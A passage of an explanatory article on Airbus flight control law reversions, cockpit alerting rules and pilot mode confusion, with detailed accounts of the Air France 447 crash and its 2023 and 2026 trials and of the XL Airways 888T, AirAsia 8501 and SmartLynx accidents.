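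| 777 to direct mode | "PRI FLIGHT COMPUTERS", caution light | Beeper |

If the autopilot disconnects at the same moment, it has its own, louder alarm.

The Airbus speed scale also changes. In normal law, it has one strip that begins at the alpha prot speed and another that begins at the alpha max speed. In alternate law, according to the Airbus training manual that Albright summarises, a single black and red strip replaces both, and its top marks the speed at which the stall warning sounds, 3% above the stall speed. An aircraft that stalls at 150 knots in level flight would trigger the warning at about 155 knots, or at about 219 knots in a 2 g turn, so the strip moves up the scale as the pilot tightens a turn.

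### Mode, consequence and cause

"ALTN LAW" names a mode, which helps only a pilot who remembers what the mode does. Remembering may not be enough, because alternate law covers several combinations of functions. The Qantas A330 that pitched down in 2008 was in alternate law without automatic trim, which a pilot would not expect from the name. The 777's "FLIGHT CONTROL MODE" is even vaguer, and the crew has to get the details from memory or a checklist.

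The messages "PROT LOST" and "USE MAN PITCH TRIM" describe consequences of a reversion. The trim message is more useful because it gives the action the pilot must take. "PROT LOST" does not specify which protections are lost, and load factor protection remains in both versions of alternate law.

The cause of a reversion is the hardest thing to announce, because the computers often can't identify it. They detect that two airspeeds disagree, but the disagreement looks the same whether it comes from ice, insects or an electrical fault. On Lufthansa 1829, technicians on the ground used the three angle-of-attack values to work out that two vanes had frozen, but the pilots did not have those values in front of them. The messages on Air France 447 likewise listed effects of the lost airspeed data but not the loss itself.

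### The rules

Paragraph 25.1322 of the US certification rules covers alerts, which the FAA defines as indications meant to draw the crew's attention to something abnormal. The original rule took effect in 1977 and dealt with coloured lights. The current version, from 2010, sets three alert levels. A warning is red and calls for immediate awareness and action. A caution is amber or yellow and calls for immediate awareness but later action. An advisory may need later action or none. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, and under guidance collected by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), each should also have its own tone.

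The A330 and 777 signal a reversion with a caution. This suits most reversions, since an aircraft flying level before the change will usually still be flying level just after it. But an aircraft that has lost its stall protection can become much more dangerous minutes later if the pilot lets it slow down.

Until recently, no general rule required an aircraft to show the crew which control law is active. The FAA's *Electronic Flight Control System* (2014) imposed this requirement through special conditions for any mode that significantly changes or degrades normal handling. The 2024 rewrite of 25.671 extended it to all new designs. The FAA's guidance, *AC 25.671-1*, also recommends an alert when a mode change removes protections and the loss significantly degrades handling.

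The same guidance gives pilot response times to use when analysing a flight control failure. The manufacturer should normally allow at least one second for the pilot to recognise the need to act. Above 1,000 feet, it should then add one second for reaction in manual flight, or three seconds if the autopilot was on or one pilot has to hand control to the other. In cruise on autopilot, the total is at least four seconds, plus any time needed to operate a disconnect switch. These figures suit a failure with one obvious remedy, but not one where the pilot has to work out what "alternate law" means for the next ten minutes of flight.

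A broader rule, 25.1302, addresses human error. The eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires equipment to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" and to give pilots information they can use as quickly as their task requires. As far as practicable, the design must also help crews manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* includes almost the same text for Europe. The error-management requirement excludes errors of skill in manual flying. It may not cover a pilot who overcontrols an aircraft in alternate 2, but it does cover one who overcontrols because they believe the aircraft is still in normal law.

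The US rule dates from 2013, long after the A330 and 777 entered service. GAMA (2023) reviewed human factors recommendations that followed the 737 MAX accidents and covered the rule's guidance as one of twelve topics.

### One input, two effects

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode a system is in, or about what that mode does. In a well-known example, pilots of early A320s used one autopilot knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A setting of "-3.3" meant an angle of 3.3°, and "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute.

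At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 3.3° descent in flight path angle mode loses about 820 feet per minute. A descent of 3,300 feet per minute in vertical speed mode is four times as fast. From 3,000 feet above the ground, the pilot would have nearly four minutes before impact in the first mode and 55 seconds in the second. Investigators considered confusion between the two modes a likely explanation for the crash of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 people. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate of descent with four digits.

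Reversion makes it easy to misuse the stick, because a full pull that is safe in normal law can stall the aircraft in alternate law.

### What pilots know about their modes

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, a computer that stores the planned route and directs the autopilot along it. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Surprise was less common among pilots who had flown other highly automated aircraft (42%, against 72% of those who had not), but only 19 respondents had that experience. Because only 15% of the pilots replied, those with problems to report may be overrepresented.

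Twenty-eight of the pilots' incident reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, the pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that the aircraft could not hold at a safe speed, so the autopilot switched to a mode that protected the speed instead. The rate of climb or descent could then change sharply. Three pilots wrote that after a partial failure they could not tell which functions were still working.

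Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots, 14 of whom had airline experience on the 737-300, fly a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle, although three realised their mistake when prompted.

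Pilots had larger gaps in their knowledge of failures. During the approach, the researchers simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides the descent. Just over half of the pilots correctly described the consequences at about 3,000 feet, but only 15% knew what the same failure would do below 1,500 feet, where the autopilots disconnect. Some of these results came from asking pilots questions rather than observing their actions, so the pilots might have coped better in flight than their explanations suggest. Still, pilots can operate a system well for years without learning how it behaves when part of it fails, because they don't see those failures on normal flights.

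The two researchers later ran a full-mission simulation of the A320 and found that mode errors and surprises still occurred. By then they were more concerned with errors of omission, in which the pilot fails to notice and stop an action the automation started by itself.

### Mode errors in airline service

A joint working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers published the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* in 2013. The group reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary incident reports, and received data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights.

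Investigators had cited mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents, or about seven. The group also analysed more than 2,200 of the observers' written accounts. The way pilots used modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings for use of automation during climb and descent. Neither figure is an error rate, because the group had chosen accidents that involved managing the flight path, and the 40% is a share of bad ratings, not of flights.

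MITRE quotes an analysis of incident and accident reports that gives a much lower figure, with lack of mode awareness a factor in 6%. Its explanation is that people can hardly report what they were not aware of. The two percentages also measure different things, since a pilot can select the wrong mode and still know which mode is active.

All these figures concern autopilot and flight management modes. Control law reversions are much rarer, so pilots get even less practice recognising them.

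The working group found that crews who called out and cross-checked each mode, as procedures required, could still become confused. The crews that avoided confusion anticipated what a mode would do and discussed it beforehand. In slides from the RAeS Human Factors Group (2000), a NASA, Boeing and University of Illinois team asked whether 747-400 pilots miss mode changes because they scan their instruments poorly or because they don't know what to expect. The observers' accounts fit the second explanation better. If it is right, a brighter symbol for alternate law will help pilots less than knowing in advance what the aircraft will do in it.

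### Finding the confusion before a pilot does

Formal methods can find some of these traps while a system is still being designed. An analyst describes the machine as a set of states, with rules for how each event moves it from one state to another, and writes a second, simpler description of what a pilot believes about the machine. A program called a model checker runs every possible sequence of events through both descriptions and lists the sequences after which they don't match.

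The table applies this to an A320 whose alternate law changes to direct law when the landing gear goes down. One pilot thinks the aircraft is always in normal law. The other knows about alternate law but has forgotten the effect of lowering the gear.

| Events | Aircraft | First pilot expects | Second pilot expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull fully back | Angle of attack stops at its limit | The same | The same |
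| Lose air data, pull fully back | Can stall | Angle of attack stops at its limit | Can stall |
| Lose air data, lower gear, slow down | Pilot must trim by hand | Automatic trim | Automatic trim |

The first pilot's model fails after two events and the second pilot's after three. For the case in the third row, Airbus lists the coming change to direct law on the status page so that the crew can read about it before lowering the gear.

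A model checker can also find states that no pilot could tell apart. An A330 gives no message when its computers reject one of three air data sources. If another source then fails, the aircraft may go into alternate law, whereas the same failure with all three in use would have left it in normal law. The displays look the same in both cases before that failure. Training cannot fix this, because the pilot lacks the information needed to predict the outcome.

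John Rushby of SRI International applied the method to an MD-88 autopilot that had surprised a crew in a NASA simulation. The aircraft was levelling off when the captain adjusted the rate of climb. The adjustment cancelled the level-off, and the aircraft climbed past its assigned altitude. The model checker found the same sequence from a short description of the autopilot and of what a pilot would reasonably believe about it.

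The weak point of this analysis is its description of what the pilot believes. If the analyst invents those beliefs, the result shows where a pilot who held them would go wrong, but not how many pilots hold them. Studies like that of Sarter and Woods can provide that evidence.

### Should the crew see more or less?

An air data failure can set off several alarms within seconds, and each extra message distracts the pilots from flying. Manufacturers told the PARC/CAST group that modern displays can overload pilots with information. Some airlines told the group they had emphasised mode awareness so much that pilots paid too little attention to the flight path. Alerts can also lose their value if they sound too often. The FAA points out that a pilot who rolls quickly on purpose may drive a control surface to its limit, and that an alarm every time would be a nuisance.

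The case for showing pilots more information is strongest for angle of attack, because a wing stalls at a critical angle of attack, but most airliners display speed and attitude instead. If an aircraft's wings are level and its nose is 10° above the horizon while it descends along a path 20° below the horizon, the angle between the fuselage and the oncoming air is 30°. That is well beyond the stall, yet the attitude display looks like a normal climb. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator that pilots can read directly.

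Critics reply that the speed scale already includes this information in a form pilots use every day. The critical angle also falls as Mach number rises, so a reading that is safe at low altitude may be dangerous in cruise unless the display marks the changing limit. The vanes can also fail. If crews lose airspeed data, they can instead set a known combination of pitch and thrust, and the working group considered training in this very effective.

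The objection about faulty vanes can also be a reason to show more. If the Lufthansa crew had been able to call up all three angle-of-attack values, they might have noticed that two stayed fixed while the speed changed. They would not have needed those values on a normal flight, so a page they could open after a failure would add little clutter. The backup speed scale that helped the crew of the Malaysia Airlines A330 with covered probes also appeared only when needed.

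Boeing meant the 737 MAX to have, as standard, an alert for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack vanes. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought the optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not. In December 2022, Congress required Boeing to give the MAX another, calculated source of angle of attack and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings.

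## What happened on Air France 447?

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed data over the Atlantic at night. It climbed, stalled and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. The wreckage lay 3,900 metres down, and search teams took almost two years to find it. The BEA then used the flight recorders to reconstruct the flight almost second by second. Times in this section are in minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

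### Ice in the probes

The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot in the right seat, the captain's designated relief, was flying. The co-pilot in the left seat had more than twice as many flying hours as the pilot flying, and more than five times as many on that aircraft type.

The aircraft was flying at 35,000 feet in cloud and light turbulence. The crew had just turned 12° left, probably to avoid storms on the weather radar, and slowed to Mach 0.8. At that speed and height, an A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the angle at which the stall warning sounds.

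If ice crystals enter a pitot probe faster than its heater can clear them, they build up inside the tube, and the measured pressure falls towards that of the surrounding air. Pilots see no ice on the outside because the crystals bounce off. In the BEA's example, an A330 flying at 272 knots would show an airspeed of 97 knots. It would also show an altitude about 300 feet too low, because the computers use Mach number to correct the pressure from which they calculate altitude. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

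### The climb

At 0:00, two of the three airspeed readings dropped sharply within about a second of each other. The autopilot disconnected, sounding its alarm, and the drop in measured airspeed triggered a reversion to alternate 2B law. The pitch law stayed the same, but roll control became direct and stall protection was lost. The aircraft stayed in alternate 2B until impact.

A gust rolled the aircraft to the right at the same moment. The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and moved the stick left and back. The displayed altitude had probably just dropped by about 300 feet, which may have encouraged him to pull back.

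The third airspeed reading fell about two seconds later. The autothrust disconnected, which locked the engines at their current thrust. The flight directors also disappeared. These bars on each pilot's main display show which way to steer to follow the path set in the autopilot's computers.

The stall warning sounded briefly at 0:05 and again at 0:08. The BEA calculated that the second warning should have lasted about two seconds longer, and that a third should have followed. The warning triggers at a higher angle of attack when the Mach number is low. With all three probes iced, the computers calculated a very low Mach number and raised the threshold to about 10°, which silenced the warning.

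At 0:11, the co-pilot in the left seat correctly said "we've lost the speeds" and then "alternate law protections". The procedure for unreliable airspeed required the crew to switch off the flight directors and autothrust, hold the nose about 5° above the horizon and set a known thrust, but neither pilot called for it. The left-seat co-pilot began reading out failure messages in no clear order. The pilot flying was moving the stick from side to side, almost to its stops, and had raised the nose to 11° within ten seconds.

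The left-seat co-pilot then noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, without giving a target pitch or altitude. The pilot flying pushed forward several times, which lowered the nose but did not stop the climb.

At 0:31, the left-hand airspeed display became valid again, showing 223 knots. The left-seat co-pilot tried to restore the right-hand display by switching it from the second air data source to the third. But the second source was about to recover, and the third stayed wrong until about 1:01. As a result, the pilot flying, in the right seat, went longer without a valid airspeed.

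By 0:44, the roll was under control, the nose was about 6° up and the angle of attack was just under 5°. The aircraft was nearly 2,500 feet too high and still climbing, and it had lost about 50 knots.

### The stall

At 0:46, the stall warning, a synthetic voice calling "Stall, stall" and a sound like a cricket, started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying moved the thrust levers fully forward and pulled back on the stick. The aircraft began to shake, probably because the airflow was separating from the wing. By 0:52 the shaking had probably reached a level that test pilots consider enough to deter a pilot from pulling back further. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning or the shaking.

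The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, with its nose 16° up and an angle of attack of 16°. In a standard atmosphere, trading speed for 3,000 feet of height would by itself reduce a displayed airspeed of 272 knots to about 205. The displayed speed had fallen further, to 185 knots at about 1:01, because drag had come to exceed even full thrust.

By then, all three displayed airspeeds agreed and were correct. The original failure had lasted about a minute.

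The automatic trim was still working. As the pilot flying kept making nose-up inputs, the computers moved the stabiliser from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute, and it stayed there until the end of the flight. At 1:32 the left-seat co-pilot took over the controls, but the pilot flying took them back almost immediately without saying so.

The captain returned at 1:37. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, the same height as when he left, but was falling at 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40°. The stall warning stopped within seconds. The co-pilots said they had lost control and had "tried everything". To diagnose a stall, the captain would have needed to ask what had happened and in what order, but the BEA thought the urgency prevented this.

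The pilot flying seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast. At about the time the captain came into the cockpit, this pilot said "I have the impression we have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. About half a minute later, the pilot flying pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased somewhat, but no valid reading fell below 35° for the rest of the flight.

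In its last recorded second, the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet per minute (about 108 knots) with a ground speed of 107 knots, so its path was about 45° below the horizontal. The nose was 16° up, which made the angle of attack about 60°, ignoring the wind. None of the pilots had said aloud that the aircraft was stalled.

### Messages and flight directors

The message screen listed the lost functions but did not show that airspeed was unreliable. The message "PROT LOST" did not specify which protections had gone, so the pilots had to remember. The screen has seven lines and shows an arrow when more messages are waiting. The BEA thought that the accumulating messages made the crew suspect a more complicated problem than lost airspeed. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year or so, but the exercise had included no failure messages, so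 the real event looked different.

The flight directors were more actively misleading. They disappear when the autopilot's computers have fewer than two valid air data sources, and they come back automatically when two sources agree again. On their return they may be following a different target. The BEA reconstructed what they showed:

| Time | Flight director bars | Vertical target |
|---|---|---|
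| Before 0:03 | Shown | Hold cruise altitude |
| 0:03–0:12 | Gone | |
| 0:12–0:16 | Shown | Capture cruise altitude |
| 0:16–0:21 | Gone | |
| 0:21–0:31 | Shown | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 0:31–0:37 | Gone | |
| 0:37–0:38 | Shown | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 0:38–0:42 | Gone | |
| 0:42–1:35 | Shown | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

The flight director bars reappeared briefly twice more during the fall. Their climb targets evidently came from the climb already under way when the bars returned. A pilot who assumed the bars still showed how to hold the cruise altitude would have followed them upwards. During the stall warning they indicated a nose-up attitude of about 12.5°, which is also the pitch Air France crews had memorised for a stall warning just after take-off. The BEA inferred from the recorded movements that the bars probably influenced the pilot flying, because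 the aircraft's pitch stayed close to them and on average slightly above. The pilot never mentioned the bars.

Other signs pointed to overspeed. At cruise altitude, the red band for excessive speed began about ten knots above the aircraft's normal speed, while the lower limit was barely visible at the bottom of the scale. Around the time the stall warning began, a recovering probe made the measured speed jump suddenly, so the arrow that predicts speed ten seconds ahead showed an acceleration. Pilots had also learned to fear overspeed, although modern airliners tolerate it better than older ones did.

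### A stall warning that stops in a stall

The stall warning stops when the measured airspeed falls below 60 knots, the same cut-off that disabled the angle-of-attack data on the Malaysia Airlines take-off with covered probes. This is meant to prevent false warnings when the air is moving too slowly to align the angle-of-attack vanes properly. In Air France 447's deep stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped, although the angle of attack was far above the level that triggers it.

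When the pilot flying pushed the nose down about two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the speeds became valid again and the stall warning came back. Someone who relied on the warning could have concluded that pushing forward caused the stall. But the warning restarted ten times in the last three minutes, twice while the pilot was pulling back, and nobody commented on the pattern. The BEA concluded that the starts and stops made the situation more confusing for the captain. The evidence supports this better than the idea that the pilot learned from the warning to pull back.

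The altitude alert, a continuous chord, had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The crew could have silenced it with an unlit button. At 0:42, a pilot pressed the lit button next to that one and cancelled a different alert.

The stick also gave little warning of the stall. On an older aircraft, the pilot would have had to pull progressively harder as the aircraft approached the stall. Alternate law keeps the automatic trim, so the pilot of Air France 447 did not have this cue. An A330 in alternate law with too little thrust can even slow down and stall with the stick centred, although in this case the pilot was pulling.

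### How earlier crews coped

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The cases came from five airlines, and four of them were from Air France.

| What happened | Cases out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected by itself | 13 |
| Alternate law lasted until the end of the flight | 12 |
| Autothrust disconnected by itself | 10 |
| Stall warning sounded | 9 |
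| Crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event | 7 |
| Crew deliberately descended | 5 |
| Crew did not identify the airspeed as unreliable | 4 |
| Crew applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure | 0 |
| Aircraft left its flight envelope | 0 |

The longest continuous loss of valid airspeed was three minutes and twenty seconds, much longer than on Air France 447. Most of the crews held a cruise attitude or descended, and apart from those descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Only one of the stall warnings followed a distinct movement of the controls. Turbulence triggered the rest when the aircraft were already close to the warning threshold.

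The BEA also compared 17 crews' accounts of similar events, two of which overlapped with the 13 cases. Pilots found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the procedure. Some did not think it applied, because its title referred to doubtful airspeed and they were certain theirs was wrong. Many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what the aircraft was doing.

Other crews also missed the procedure or distrusted the warning, but few pulled back as much as the crew of Air France 447. One similar case was a TAM A330 in November 2003, which the BEA considered separately because it had no crew report. Both pilots pulled back after at least two probes iced up, and the nose reached 13° and the angle of attack 10°. They responded to the stall warnings by pushing forward strongly, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

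Thirteen safe outcomes are too few to show that the failure was manageable. If one crew in 30 lost the aircraft after such a failure, there would still be a 64% chance that all 13 flights ended safely. If the failure also occurred once in 100,000 flight hours, the usual limit for a "major" condition, there would be one crash every three million hours, over 300 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic condition. These rates are invented, but they show why the classification of the failure became an issue in court.

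### Who was responsible?

The BEA does not assign blame. Its summary of the accident begins with the iced probes and then describes how the crew made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, failed to connect the loss of airspeed indications with the procedure, and failed to recognise the approach to a stall and then the stall itself. A simulation supports the emphasis on the inputs by showing that, without them, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left with little change in pitch or altitude.

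But the BEA also asked whether another crew would have behaved the same way. It noted that designers expected pilots to recognise a stall within seconds, although an airline pilot might experience an approach to a stall only a few times in a career. It made 41 safety recommendations on subjects including training, cockpit design, certification and the handling of incident reports.

French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were criminally liable. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021. At the trial, prosecutors argued that a conviction was "impossible", according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*. The court acquitted both companies of manslaughter on 17 April 2023. It found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France, but no definitive link between these acts and the crash,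 according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023).

Prosecutors appealed, and this time they asked for a conviction. The second trial lasted eight weeks, and the airline and the manufacturer disagreed bitterly about the cause of the accident. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

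In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris lists four faults by Airbus:

- It did not add a message explaining the origin of the failure, which the court thought it should have done after the first incidents in which all three probes were affected.
- It had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure before the accident. The court cited experts who believed the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
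- It kept the failure classed as "major" when a "hazardous" classification would have allowed regulators to require changes or ground the aircraft.
- It was slow to pass on what it knew about high-altitude icing to airlines, and so to their pilots.

The court found Air France at fault because its training did not prepare crews for this situation and because it failed to act properly on its pilots' reports of iced probes in 2008 and 2009.

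The court held that each fault had contributed to the deaths in an indirect but certain way. It rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone had caused the accident and called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). Both courts had found negligence, so they disagreed mainly about causation.

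The evidence is stronger for some of the individual faults than for others. A message about unreliable airspeed would have repeated something the left-seat co-pilot had said by 0:11, but it might still have led the crew to the right procedure and stopped them searching the other messages for a different problem. The case for better stall training is stronger, because the pilot flying responded to a high-altitude stall by applying full thrust and raising the nose, much as crews had learned to do near the ground. The court's reliance on the experts' view of recovery at 35,000 feet is harder to assess. The BEA thought that by about 2:00, when the aircraft had fallen to 31,500 feet, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

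Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus points out that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and prosecutors' earlier submissions. Air France replied that courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). No decision has been reported. The appeals could take years, and a lawyer for the families said another full trial was possible, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

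SNPL, the French pilots' union and a party to the case, welcomed the conviction. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the union argues that the accident cannot be reduced to an isolated human error.

### What did the change of law contribute?

The aircraft climbed because the pilot flying pulled back on the stick. The same pull in normal law would have started much the same climb, since the stick commanded load factor in pitch both before and after the reversion. The change was more noticeable in roll, where the aircraft responded more sharply to sideways stick movements. The pilot flying took about 40 seconds to bring the roll under control, which probably left less attention for pitch.

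The loss of stall protection mattered more. In normal law with good data, this protection would have prevented the stall however hard the pilot pulled back on the sidestick. The BEA thought the pilot flying might not have understood what the reversion meant and might still have believed the aircraft could not stall, which would have made the stall warning seem false.

In one respect, direct law might have been safer than alternate 2B. Without automatic trim, the stabiliser would have stayed near 3° unless the pilot moved it, so the pilot would have had less nose-up control available to stall the aircraft. But direct law also makes the elevators very sensitive at high speed, and a pilot who was already overcontrolling in roll might have overcontrolled in pitch too.

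The reversion also continued after the failure ended. By 0:42, air data sources 1 and 2 were both correct again, and the autopilot's computers were using them to drive the flight directors, but the flight control computers had already rejected both sources for the rest of the flight. If they had accepted the sources and restored normal law then, four seconds before the long stall warning began, its stall protection would probably have prevented the stall.

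However, agreement between two airspeed sources was poor evidence that they had recovered. The flight directors had also returned at 0:12 and 0:21, when sources 1 and 3 were both wrong, so any two sources that agreed included a wrong one. In two of the 13 earlier cases, crews re-engaged an autopilot while two airspeeds agreed and both were wrong. A computer that restored normal law on the same evidence could have applied stall or overspeed protection at the wrong speed. To restore normal law safely, the computers would have needed an airspeed check independent of the pitot probes.

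## What do other flights in degraded modes show?

Air France 447 lost its normal law because ice blocked its pitot probes. Other crews have flown in degraded modes after different failures, including a cracked solder joint, the wrong oil in a trim mechanism and a lightning strike. Some of these crews had dealt with the same fault several times before it contributed to an accident.

### XL Airways 888T

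On 27 November 2008, two pilots from XL Airways Germany and one from Air New Zealand were checking an A320 near Perpignan, in southern France, before its return to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease. Three days earlier, maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft, probably without masking its angle-of-attack sensors properly. Unknown to the pilots, water got into the sensors and later froze, fixing vane 1 at 4.2° and vane 2 at 3.7°, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's final report.

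One item on their list was a test of the stall protection, in which the pilot slows the aircraft in normal law and pulls the stick fully back. Airbus's manual required a height of at least 10,000 feet, a briefing on the lowest speeds to expect, and a plan for stopping the test if the protection failed. But a controller had refused to allow test manoeuvres in ordinary airspace, so the crew were fitting in checks where they could. According to AIN's *A320 Accident Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010), the BEA found this improvisation added to their workload. They began the stall protection test at about 4,000 feet without reviewing the speed limits.

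The frozen vanes kept the protection from activating and let the automatic trim continue past alpha prot, where it normally stops. As the aircraft slowed, the trim moved the stabiliser to fully nose-up. At 99 knots, the healthy third vane set off the stall warning.

The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward. The aircraft rolled and pitched so sharply that its airspeed readings diverged, and the computers reverted to direct law, which has no automatic trim. The display showed "USE MAN PITCH TRIM", but nobody turned the trim wheel. The stall warning stopped and the speed rose to 138 knots, which nearly doubled the aerodynamic force on the mis-set stabiliser. Full thrust also pushed the nose up, and the captain could not hold it down even with the stick fully forward.

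When the crew retracted the landing gear, the pitch law changed from direct to alternate, according to FlightGlobal's *Crashed A320 attempted slow-flight test at low altitude*. This fits the A320's logic, which replaces alternate law with direct law when the gear is down. The nose pitched up to 57°, the speed fell to 40 knots, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

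The BEA's list of contributing factors, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, includes the low height of the test and the crew's failure to notice the stabiliser's position, trim by hand or reduce thrust. The BEA also recommended that EASA study how to improve either the warnings for a change of law or crews' training in recognising one. The pilots had deliberately tested the controls in alternate law earlier in the flight, so they knew that the laws could change, but this did not help them when one changed unexpectedly.

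### AirAsia 8501

On 28 December 2014, an Indonesia AirAsia A320 was cruising at 32,000 feet from Surabaya to Singapore when its rudder travel limiter failed. This device restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. The crew followed the displayed procedure, using buttons on the overhead panel to switch two flight augmentation computers off and on, one at a time. That cleared the fault, but it came back twice in the next 13 minutes, and the crew cleared it the same way each time.

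The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators, concludes that the crew responded differently to the fourth failure, probably by resetting the computers' circuit breakers. The flight recorder showed the same pattern as three days earlier, when an engineer had reset the breakers on the ground. The same captain was in command that day and saw the engineer do it.

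These breakers were not on Airbus's list of those that crews could reset in flight. However, Airbus's handbook also told crews to "fully understand the consequences" before acting on other computers, and KNKT thought the captain might have believed he met this condition. Pushing the breakers back in restored power to the computers but not their functions, because the crew also had to switch the overhead buttons off and on again.

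With both computers out, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the aircraft went into alternate law. The rudder had moved 2° to the left, and nothing corrected it. The aircraft rolled left at 6° per second. Neither pilot moved a stick for nine seconds, by which time the bank angle had reached 54°.

The co-pilot, who was flying, then pulled back on the stick while trying to level the wings. The aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning sounded. The warning stopped when the co-pilot eased the stick forward, but a second later he or she pulled back again. The captain called "level... level", which could have referred to the wings or the nose, and then "pull down", a contradictory instruction.

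The captain also began to use the other stick. An Airbus adds the two pilots' inputs together unless one of them takes priority by pressing a button. The co-pilot was pulling almost fully back and the captain was pushing slightly forward, so the combined command was still nose-up. A voice normally announces "DUAL INPUT", but the stall warning suppressed it.

The aircraft reached 38,500 feet and banked as far as 104° before falling. By about 29,000 feet, the crew had brought the wings level and the nose close to the horizon. But the angle of attack was about 40°, and the aircraft kept falling at an average of 12,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 162 people on board died.

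The original fault came from a cracked solder joint and was fairly harmless. If the crew had left it alone, the rudder limiter would have stayed at its last setting, and the autopilot and normal law would have kept working. The contributing factors KNKT identified include the airline's failure to resolve a recurring fault, the interruption of power to the computers, and the crew's handling of the aircraft in alternate law.

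The pilots had practised recovering at the first signs of a stall, but not from a full stall with the nose level. They had also not received upset recovery training on the A320. The airline cited a training manual's statement that fly-by-wire "eliminates the need for upset recovery maneuvers to be trained on protected Airbus". Even if that is true in normal law, it does not cover flights on which the protections have failed.

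### The SmartLynx A320 at Tallinn

On 28 February 2018, a SmartLynx instructor was teaching four students to land an A320 at Tallinn, Estonia. In each touch-and-go, the aircraft landed, rolled along the runway and took off again. An A320's stabiliser automatically returns to zero after touchdown, so the instructor held the trim wheel to stop the stabiliser at the take-off setting.

The Estonian Safety Investigation Bureau's *Accident, Loss of Control with Airbus A320-214* (2019) describes how a faulty mechanism repeatedly disabled pitch control in one or both of the elevator and aileron computers. The mechanism should have signalled to the computers that someone was holding the wheel, but it worked only intermittently, probably because it contained oil of the wrong viscosity.

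The aircraft displayed the fault messages only above 1,500 feet, so the crew saw a computer fault during the climb, some time after the instructor had held the wheel, and had little reason to connect the two. They reset the computers nine times, as the handbook allowed. They missed one fault, so the first elevator and aileron computer was still out of action when the last student began to fly.

On that student's third touch-and-go, the second computer also dropped out, and control of the elevators passed to the backup spoiler and elevator computers. But the left landing gear had bounced for about a second, close to the 1.02-second threshold these computers use to determine whether the aircraft is airborne. Their command and monitor channels are not synchronised, so one channel applied the flight law and the other the ground law. Both backup computers received the same landing gear signal,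 and both stopped controlling the elevators.

The aircraft was now in mechanical backup in pitch, with the elevators locked at neutral. A red "MAN PITCH TRIM ONLY" message appeared and an alarm sounded just as the student was pulling back to take off. The instructor took over and held the stick almost fully back for 14 seconds. The stick had no effect on pitch but still controlled roll, which may have made the failure harder to recognise.

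The aircraft gained enough speed to lift off by itself and reached 48 feet. The crew had briefly reduced thrust and partly retracted the flaps, and the aircraft sank back onto the runway at 192 knots, 18 seconds after the red message appeared. The impact damaged both engines and pitched the nose up.

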